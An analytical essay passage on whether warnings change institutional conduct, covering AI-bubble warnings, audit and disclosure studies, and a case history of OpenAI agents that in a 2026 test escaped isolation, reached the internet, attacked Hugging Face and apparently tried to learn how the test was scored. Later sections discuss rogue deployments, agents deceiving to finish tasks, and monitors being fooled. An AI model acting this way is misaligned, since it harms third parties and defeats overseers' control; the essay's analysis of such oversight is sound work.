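Under the committee's rules, national authorities must calculate the gap and take it into account, but may then set the buffer wherever they think best. If the formula had been binding, a high gap would have been enough to raise the buffer during a boom, even if clever people argued that a new era had begun. The authorities had good reasons for wanting discretion. A long boom pushes up the trend, which makes the gap look smaller, and after a crash the gap can stay negative for years while new dangers build up. Borio and his colleagues had also chosen the indicator after seeing which ones would have worked before 2008.

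In practice, officials have relied on their judgment. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee announced a buffer of 0.5% in March 2016 and cancelled it in July, after the vote to leave the European Union. The buffer had reached 1% when the Covid pandemic began in March 2020, and the committee cut it to zero within days to keep banks lending. The buffer rose to 2%, the committee's normal setting, in July 2023, although credit in Britain was well below its trend and the formula alone would have produced zero. As of 2025, the Fed had never set its buffer above zero.

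So persuasion still matters, but the people to be persuaded are now a small committee with a legal duty to consider the question regularly. This is some improvement on 2005, when a central banker could listen to Rajan without having to decide anything. The buffer also covers only banks, so a boom that companies finance by selling shares and bonds can grow very large without affecting the buffer much.

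### Warnings about AI share prices since October 2025

On 8 October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that share prices appeared stretched on several measures, particularly for technology companies focused on AI, and that the risk of a sharp fall had increased. According to Bloomberg Government's *BOE Says Soaring AI Valuations Risk Sharp Market Correction* (2025), the committee thought these shares would be especially vulnerable if people became less optimistic about what AI would do. The five largest companies made up nearly 30% of the S&P 500, the highest proportion in 50 years.

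Some of the people building the technology had said similar things. Fortune (2025) recalled that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had set off a fall in technology shares in August by using the word "bubble", and that Jeff Bezos of Amazon had since spoken of an "industrial bubble" that would still prove worthwhile. In the two months after Altman's remark, AI companies announced several deals worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A company can expect the industry as a whole to lose money and still invest heavily, if it thinks that spending enough will make it one of the survivors.

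The Bank of England repeated the warning in December, when it judged American share prices to be close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reported that the IMF and the OECD, a research body for the governments of mostly rich countries, had also given warnings. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* reported that in July 2026 the committee found prices had become even more stretched.

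By autumn, the warnings were more about debt. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), written for the IMF and dated 13 October, described how AI companies and their suppliers finance each other. A chipmaker may invest in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. If the AI company gets into trouble, the chipmaker loses sales as well as the value of its investment. The IMF had examined 14 such deals made since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt, in return for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Vamvakidis and Wu recommended that regulators limit borrowing in the industry, for instance by making banks hold more capital against loans to it and capping how much they lend.

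The Bank of England published its next report on 26 November. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimated that the largest technology companies would issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, and that their debts and other commitments exceeded $4 trillion. Some of those commitments do not appear on the companies' balance sheets, which makes it hard for lenders to judge whether the companies can meet them.

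The Bank's actions were much weaker than its warnings. In the autumn of 2026 the committee kept the countercyclical buffer at 2%, as Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reported. That rate had applied since July 2023, so it cannot have been a response to warnings that began in October 2025. On the day of its December 2025 warning, the Bank lowered its benchmark for the main capital requirement on British banks from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. Its November 2026 report described the completed capital review as supporting growth. Meanwhile, the British government was encouraging people to buy shares by cutting the amount they could save tax-free in cash.

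In the Bank's defence, it cannot control American share prices. Its job is to make sure that British banks survive a fall in them, and it believed that they would. It also thought some banks had become less important to the financial system since it set the old benchmark. If it was right, a higher buffer would have made loans more expensive for little benefit. The IMF's figures are less reassuring about banks elsewhere. In its severe downturn scenario, banks holding 22% of the world's bank assets would end up below their required capital, compared with 18% a year earlier.

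Share prices then fell. The S&P 500 set a record on 6 October 2026 and was within 1.2% of it on 28 October (Choe, 2026, *S&P 500 pulls within 1.2% of its all-time high*). On 20 November it fell by about 3.6% and closed at 6,918, more than 10% below the record, a fall that Wall Street calls a correction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, collected the explanations offered that day, including slower building of data centres, higher borrowing costs and the resignation of the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Most of the analysts he quoted expected the drop to pass. He also cited a study by the broker E*Trade, which found that five of the 14 earlier corrections since 1983 had turned into falls of 20% or more.

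Prices recovered somewhat the following week, but Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the index was still heading for its worst November since 2008. Prices fell again on 4 December, after reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Nvidia lost 7.8% that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was down 12% in the afternoon, while companies outside technology held up much better.

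Part of the warning has therefore come true, roughly as the Bank described, since doubts about AI profits were among the causes. But the Bank was concerned about damage to lending and the wider economy. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that effects on other markets had been limited and the British financial system had been resilient. The warning would be vindicated if further falls led to failed loans and a shortage of credit, and would look like a false alarm if AI revenues caught up with the promises. Neither had happened by early December 2026.

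The S&P 500 closed at 6,754 on the day of the Bank's first warning. Fourteen months later, on 4 December, it closed at 7,297, more than 5% below its record. An investor who sold on the day of the warning and stayed out had by then missed a gain of about 8%, before dividends. Even on the worst day of the November fall, the index was 2% above its level at the time of the warning.

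## Experiments and before-and-after studies of whether warnings change conduct

Case histories can't show what people would have done without a warning. Nobody knows, for example, what investors would have done in October 2025 if the Bank of England had said nothing about AI shares. A few researchers have tried to measure the effect of warnings by comparing people who received one with people who did not, or by comparing conduct before and after a warning. They mostly studied modest matters, such as when to salt a road or how well a program classifies photographs.

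### Central banks' warnings and share prices

Many central banks, like the Bank of England, publish regular reports on dangers to the financial system. Benjamin Born, Michael Ehrmann and Marcel Fratzscher (2014), in *Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability*, studied more than 1,000 such reports and speeches from 37 central banks over 14 years. They scored how optimistic each one was, and compared the change in share prices after its release with the change they would otherwise have expected. Share prices rose more than expected after optimistic reports, and the gain could last. Pessimistic reports had no such effect.

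Central banks usually set a report's publication date well ahead, so a sudden market scare is unlikely to explain both the report and the price change. An official giving a speech, however, can respond to that week's news. In a working-paper version, Born and colleagues found that speeches and interviews had little effect on returns and tended to make prices more volatile, while reports made them less volatile. They were more hopeful about warnings in an earlier draft, concluding that central banks could move markets even when arguing against a boom, so the weak result for pessimistic reports may depend on details of the analysis.

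Central banks also care more about changing conduct such as lending than about moving share prices. If a bank lent less to property developers after reading a gloomy report, this study would not detect it. Londono, Claessens and Correa (2021), in *Financial Stability Governance and Central Bank Communications*, examined instead whether financial conditions kept worsening after central banks' communications. Among 24 central banks, communication did more to prevent this where the central bank sat on a committee with other regulators. Countries with such committees may differ in other ways, but the result fits the contrast between Reddy, who could raise capital requirements himself, and the Bank for International Settlements, which could only publish.

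### False alarms on icy roads and in tornado country

Roulston and Smith had to guess how quickly the villagers would lose patience when they calculated how often the boy should cry wolf. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) measured something similar in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. For each of a series of simulated nights, participants saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and a recommendation, then chose whether to pay for salting a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. Some groups got recommendations with more false alarms than others.

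InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes an experiment in which 354 participants showed a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect. Those who got more false alarms followed the advice less often and made worse decisions. Cutting false alarms slightly made no clear difference, but telling people the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions. Because the experimenters controlled the false alarms, they can be fairly confident that false alarms caused the effect. The experiment doesn't show whether people would behave the same way with lives at stake, or after three warnings in ten years rather than dozens in one sitting.

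About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 with the share of false alarms in each area, controlling for other influences such as the tornado's strength. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. The study did not directly observe whether people ignored warnings, and areas with many false alarms may also be more dangerous for reasons it did not account for.

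People seem not to know how often their local warnings are wrong, although one might expect them to have some idea if false alarms make them complacent. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, who overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings. Their estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to their county's actual rate, and the actual rate did not predict whether they took protective action. Another survey also found that people did not know their county's rate, but those in counties with more false alarms responded differently.

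The size of the effect outside the laboratory is therefore uncertain, but LeClerc and Joslyn's remedy of stating a probability costs almost nothing.

### What voters reward

People can believe a warning and still gain little by acting on it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared county votes in US presidential elections with federal spending on natural disasters. The president's party gained votes from relief spending but not from preparedness spending, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

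On those figures, a president interested only in votes would do better to spend on relief after a flood than on preparing for one. The study does not show that any president reasons this way. Governments don't hand out relief at random, so some of the apparent gain in votes may have another cause, and voters may not know about preparedness spending. AI developers may have a similar problem, since customers notice a better model but not an accident that safeguards prevented. This is only an analogy, because customers don't choose products the way voters choose presidents.

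### The Gender Shades audit and its follow-up

The closest thing to a controlled test of whether demonstrating a fault changes what AI companies do comes from face analysis. In 2017 several companies sold software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru assembled photographs of members of parliament from six countries and used them to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). The photographs were much better balanced by sex and skin colour than the usual test sets, in which about 80% or more of the faces had lighter skin. *Gender Shades* (2018) reported that the products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

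Buolamwini and Gebru gave the three companies the results in December 2017, in a version of the paper that named no company. They published the names the following February. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos, two companies the original audit had not covered (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

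| Company | Named in the 2018 audit | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 | Error for all faces, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

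Amazon's and Kairos's products made no errors on lighter-skinned men, so their results in August 2018 were similar to those of the other three companies before the audit. This is a good test because it includes measurements from before and after the warning, on photographs that no company had been given. It also has a comparison group of companies in the same business, which could read about the fault and check their own products for it. Kairos had even responded to the audit publicly. The main difference between the two groups was whether an outsider had published a company's own error rate.

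The largest weakness is that nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women may have fallen by only about 3 percentage points if it started at IBM's level, or by about 19 points, as much as Microsoft's, if it started at 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose the comparison companies at random, but picked Amazon after learning that it was promoting its software to police and Kairos because of its public response. All five companies may have been working on better software anyway, although IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions.

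The repair was also narrow. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only the cases in which its software was more than 99% confident. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 programs, a majority of the industry, on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. To improve its training data, IBM built a new collection from photographs on the website Flickr, but the people in them had not agreed to this use.

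Amazon disputed the follow-up when it came out, saying the researchers had tested an outdated version. In June 2020, during the US protests for racial equality, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and later extended the suspension. IBM left the facial recognition market, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until the government regulated it. A third test on the original photographs would now be difficult because AJL, the organisation Buolamwini founded, no longer provides them. Its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains that European data protection law covers many of the images.

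### Repeated scores for transparency

A larger project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, has scored AI companies three times since 2023. The scores are based on 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company tells the public, such as what data it trained a model on and whether it tested the model for risks before release. At the launch, one of the project's founders hoped low scores would motivate companies to improve, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Six companies have taken part in every round.

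| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies in the round | 37 | 58 | 41 |

All six companies scored higher within seven months of their first score, and all six later fell back. The researchers changed their method both times, so the scores alone don't show that companies respond to embarrassment and then get used to it. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, in which companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions, and this accounted for much of the rise. Publishing new information because an outsider asked is still a change in conduct, though one that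 took fairly little effort.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine questions unchanged, added 55 and made several others stricter, so a lower score does not by itself mean that a company disclosed less. Some companies did disclose less, however. In 2024 AI21 Labs revealed how much computing power and energy it had used in training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy.

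Scores were lowest on topics where disclosure could hurt the company. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies treat their computing resources as a competitive secret. Yet IBM raised its score from 64 to 95, and the smaller company Writer went from 56 to 72. Both sell mainly to other businesses, which want to know what they are building on. A public score may therefore work best on companies whose customers already want this information. Nobody tracked similar companies that the researchers left alone, so there is no comparison group to confirm this.

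Promises to the White House are harder to evaluate. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple, which had signed only that July, to 83% for OpenAI. For 11 of the 16 companies, they found no public evidence on one of the more important promises, to protect *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

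The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues think the early signers' existing practices fitted the commitments better. Nobody had scored the companies before they signed, so the study can't show whether the promises changed anything. A company could also score low on a promise it had kept without saying so, or score high on one that didn't apply to it. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made pictures and sound, but only eight made models that produce either.

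In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 companies described how they protect their model weights, and they credit the Index with prompting some of those disclosures. The two studies cover different sets of companies and use different criteria, but asking a precise question and publishing the scores seems to have drawn out information that a general promise to a government had not.

### Reports of individual flaws

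In *coordinated disclosure*, a security researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, then publishes it after a fixed time. Buolamwini and Gebru modelled their approach to the companies on this. Publication seems to speed up fixes to ordinary software. In 2010 Ashish Arora and three colleagues found that once a flaw was public, the software's maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

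*SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's role in finding software flaws, examined 1,417 reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that gives software makers 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, which suggests that many makers work to the deadline. In 2026, Google took a median of 36 to 45 days to handle outside reports about its Chrome browser, but 16 to 26 days for reports that credited an AI system with the discovery.

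Responses to one security flaw allow a rough comparison between AI providers. *Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that an eavesdropper could often work out the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the data packets. The researchers reported this to 28 providers in June 2025 and held back publication until November. By then they could name four that had dealt with it: OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft. Others declined to fix it, and several never answered despite repeated reminders. The researchers could demonstrate the flaw on request, so disbelief is unlikely to explain most of the inaction. Some providers may have judged, perhaps correctly, that the risk to their users was too small to justify the work.

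Many AI companies have no channel for reporting flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) covers the policies of 264 companies, of which 64% had such a channel and 18% explicitly recognised flaws specific to AI. Companies generally updated their policies only after academic papers and real incidents had revealed the problems.

The number of reports matters too, because the same engineers have to deal with many correct warnings. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Security teams for versions of Linux, who had no access to the model, still fixed the flaws it found a median of one day after publication. But the data include only flaws that someone had already fixed and disclosed, another case of selection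 on the outcome. *SoK* found that the flaws in most reports sent in bulk remained unfixed.

### When the remedy is delay

Companies in these studies responded best when an outsider named them and measured a fault that was cheap to repair and easy to measure again. The Gender Shades audit had all of these features, so it can't show which mattered most. The Transparency Index suggests that cost matters a great deal. It names companies and scores them repeatedly, and they know another round is likely, yet most still say little about their training data. Many companies also failed to act on the chatbot flaw, even though it was specific and had been demonstrated.

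Acting on some of the gravest warnings about AI would be much more expensive, because it would mean holding back a model or developing it more slowly. Suppose a new model would add a tenth, or $5 billion, to a developer's annual revenue. Holding it back for three months would cost $1.25 billion, while correcting a fault like the one in the face software might cost $1 million. If each measure would entirely prevent a harm that would cost the company $10 billion, the action threshold is a probability of one in 10,000 for the repair and one in eight for the delay. A developer could therefore respond quickly to every warning that is cheap to act on and ignore every expensive one, while being equally rational about both.

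The effect of a delay is also harder to check. Raji and Buolamwini could measure how far Microsoft's error rate had fallen, but there is no similar measure when a developer waits three months and nothing goes wrong. Customers may reward the delay no more than voters reward preparedness.

The three companies in the original audit of face analysis software repaired their products in about two to six months. More than two years after the audit, during mass protests, IBM left the facial recognition market and Microsoft refused to sell the technology to police. The evidence of errors alone had not been enough to prompt these decisions. Facial recognition was a small part of what these companies sold, whereas AI models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

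A developer can make a warning that calls for delay more like an audit by agreeing in advance which test result would make it wait, as safety frameworks try to do. The developer then has a specific fault to correct and a test to pass before release. Waiting would still be expensive, and if rivals are likely to release similar models anyway, it would prevent less of the harm, which raises the threshold for waiting further.

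## What OpenAI was told before the Hugging Face attack and what it changed after

OpenAI had to weigh safety against delay in the first half of 2026. Outside experts, METR and two of its own employees each warned about the safeguards on its most capable models. In July, some of those models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI received the warnings and caused the harm within about six months, so the warnings and the harm can be compared more closely than in most case histories.

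Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but about 1,200 communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) suggests that their main aim was to learn how the test was scored. The agents obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were responsible.

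### Three warnings

The February warning was about a safeguard in OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. The framework has two capability thresholds. A model that reaches the lower one, High, needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. One of the safeguards for High covers models that OpenAI uses heavily in its own research, and is meant to catch a model that deceives people or works against its developers' intentions. Safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI had not applied this safeguard to GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity.

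OpenAI disagreed about what the rule required, replying that the safeguard was needed only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods) (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*). OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

The experts' claim was precise about the rule and the missing safeguard, and anyone could check it against a published document, but it was much less precise about what harm would follow. After the attack, Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, argued that the agents that hacked Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. The agents had reportedly worked by themselves for days, but they ran on newer models, so OpenAI could have been right about GPT-5.3-Codex in February and still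 have needed the safeguard by July. The rule also concerned heavy internal use, while the attack happened during a test of abilities, so OpenAI might have followed the rule fully and still left the test unprotected.

METR's warning was closer to what happened. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May, METR studied the most capable internal models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It found, as its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises, that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not yet hide a large one from a company that was actively looking for it, or keep it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

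METR also reported that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. The July attack fits this description well. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that OpenAI found none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

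The match is not exact, because OpenAI had started these agents itself and knew they were running, though it did not know what they were doing. Once its investigators began looking, they traced the attack in about a day, which is consistent with METR's view that agents could not hide from an active search. By the standard used for other warnings, METR's was largely vindicated within two months. However, it covered four companies and did not identify a particular test, so an OpenAI manager who fully believed it would have known to watch agents on very hard tasks, but not which runs to watch first.

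The third warning came months before the attack, when two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages and reported on them on 29 September, in an article that The Straits Times reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees said that no extra security measures followed, according to the excerpt of the article in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

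*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same investigation, includes OpenAI's response. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every safety report seriously and had dedicated channels for raising concerns. He added that OpenAI needed to improve its security faster and had slowed some of its research.

Of the three warnings, the emails gave executives the most usable information. They described the activity and the missing protection, and OpenAI's investigation later found the same gap. The emails were written before the attack, so hindsight could not have influenced them, but the claim that nothing was done relies on the two employees' accounts.

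The emails became public because the attack had made them newsworthy, so this is another case of selection on the outcome. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other alarms its staff raised that spring, or how many concerned dangers that never appeared. Staff had certainly raised others. In November, AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reported that some had criticised the company's security practices since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The article drew on five sources and followed up OpenAI's discovery of a recording device in an executive conference room. An executive who had heard general complaints about security for four years might well have treated the emails like the earlier complaints, even though they were more specific.

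### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

In late May, about a week after METR published its report, an internal OpenAI team also noticed agents communicating and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the same kind of test that later led to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the activity.

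On 4 July the agents' activity took down an internal service, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

These were signs rather than warnings, because apparently nobody who saw them told the people in charge what harm they pointed to. The managers who handled the July outage did not know what the other team had seen in May, or at least did not grasp its importance. OpenAI could therefore receive an accurate report from METR and an accurate email from an employee while the team that had the best evidence for them had not connected it to either.

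OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on 26 August that differ slightly in how much blame it accepts. In the technical report it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they "should have". The stronger wording seems fair for the alert of 27 June, since staff had already linked it to a particular test and could have stopped that test without losing much. It is less clearly fair for the observation in May, which may have looked like one of many oddities in training.

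### Whether monitoring would have raised the alarm

Many models write out their reasoning as they work. A second AI system can read that reasoning, along with the model's actions, and alert people to anything dangerous. Before July, OpenAI used this kind of monitoring on many of its main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI later ran its monitoring system on the records of those tests and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

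This finding strongly supports the two employees, but it probably overstates the monitor's performance a little. While investigating, OpenAI tuned the monitor to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so the later test partly covered behaviour the monitor had already been tuned to detect. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June nobody did. METR's judgement that monitoring models' reasoning was likely to work gives some independent reason for confidence, although the systems it examined varied in quality. One of its researchers, acting as a misbehaving model at Anthropic, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost at once if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes.

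In the earlier made-up case, a new model adds $5 billion to a developer's annual revenue. Suppose that setting up the proper monitoring the employees wanted would delay that model by two weeks, at a cost of about $190 million. If monitoring were certain to prevent a harm of $10 billion, it would be worth the delay whenever the chance of that harm was above about 2%. But if only $1 billion of the loss would fall on the developer, the delay would be worth it to the developer only if the chance was above about 19%. An executive who thought the chance was 10% would then be acting in the company's interest, but against everyone else's, by releasing the model without waiting for monitoring.

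That calculation assumes monitoring had to delay the release. OpenAI already had monitors elsewhere, and extending them to a few risky tests might have taken only days. The emails as reported do not show whether anyone estimated the delay before rejecting the idea.

### What OpenAI changed

The first measures came within days. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", and it isolated the research model that had driven most of the attack. It stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the work resume in stages.

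On 28 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the attack had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

OpenAI published a fuller list of changes on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs gave more evidence that the model would behave well. Both measures addressed a likely cause. OpenAI had found that its training sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour had become more common during one of the runs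 behind the research model.

OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, could use tools. It estimated that monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. If the system flags that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default on 27 June, when a test continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it.

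| Measure | Status in August and September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Halt to research work that could run code or reach the internet | Some work had restarted by 18 August, but much was still paused |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Over by 18 August |
| Hold on the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still in place on 26 August |
| Monitoring of tool-using training and tests | Required, with no end date |
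| Stronger isolation of risky work | Required, but only partly in place |
| Pause in training the most powerful models | Announced in late September |

OpenAI announced the last of these after its newest models got past the new protections and reached the internet again. It also found earlier cases in its records that it had missed, according to 杨. The stronger isolation had therefore failed at least once within about two months of the attack, but this time the company found the problem itself and stopped training before anyone reported a comparable break-in.

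It is much less clear which measures were still in force in December. OpenAI had presented the monitoring and isolation rules as permanent, and nothing it announced in August suggested it would drop them. The September pause did not keep new models off the market for long, since the testing firm Artificial Analysis was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI may have finished most of that model's training before the pause, so its release does not show whether the largest run had gone ahead.

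### Being warned and being harmed

Between February and early July, OpenAI's known responses to warnings and signs were to dispute the wording of a rule, refuse to slow down testing and make some repairs to an internal service. Within a month of discovering the attack, it had paused training, postponed its largest run and committed substantially more resources to monitoring. The gap in monitoring was the same in June as in July, but by late July it had harmed another company and was widely known.

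In its August statement, OpenAI attributes the changes mainly to the attack and to early test results for Astra, an unreleased model that it thought might reach the Critical threshold. The statement does not mention the February claim, METR's report or the employees' emails. On 28 July Altman attributed a pause to the attack, and on 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical, so the attack was probably enough to cause the first pause. Either reason could explain the later measures, because OpenAI's own framework would have required stronger safeguards for a Critical model even without the attack.

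The warnings may have had an effect even without an acknowledgement from OpenAI. The company says that many of the methods it applied after July were in development well before, so somebody must have taken the danger seriously enough to start work on them. Without that work, OpenAI could hardly have extended its monitoring within weeks. A company that expects to be sued also has good reason not to announce that its own staff had warned it. In late August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to keep its documents.

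The three warnings did not prevent the break-in. OpenAI calls the attack a warning shot, a sign that people could lose control of models as capable as today's. If the main harm is a serious loss of control, then OpenAI took costly action in advance. Regulators did much less after an earlier warning shot, the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management. But OpenAI was responding to an event that had embarrassed it and exposed it to lawsuits, so its response doesn't show that it learned to trust the people who had predicted the attack.

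OpenAI's treatment of later warnings was mixed. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit security group, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations on a computer that had already been compromised. Patrick Wardle, who works there, said OpenAI did not answer the report until he contacted people he knew at the company, who then got the flaw fixed. But the same month, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. One slow reply about an ordinary software flaw is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles warnings, and the company was under intense scrutiny when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

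### Calls to slow the whole industry

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reported. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Both companies then endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

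*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta ...* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. The attack may have drawn attention to the letter without causing it, since the letter's stated reason was that companies might be close to automating AI research, and a week would have been a short time to collect more than a thousand signatures. Endorsing the letter required very little of the companies, though it may make it harder for them to oppose such tools later.

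Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement in the industry that a slowdown might be needed and that no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI was slowing down alone at the time, which suggests that a company can manage at least a short delay. But its delay was two weeks, whereas a serious slowdown might require months or years, and a rival could overtake the company in that time.

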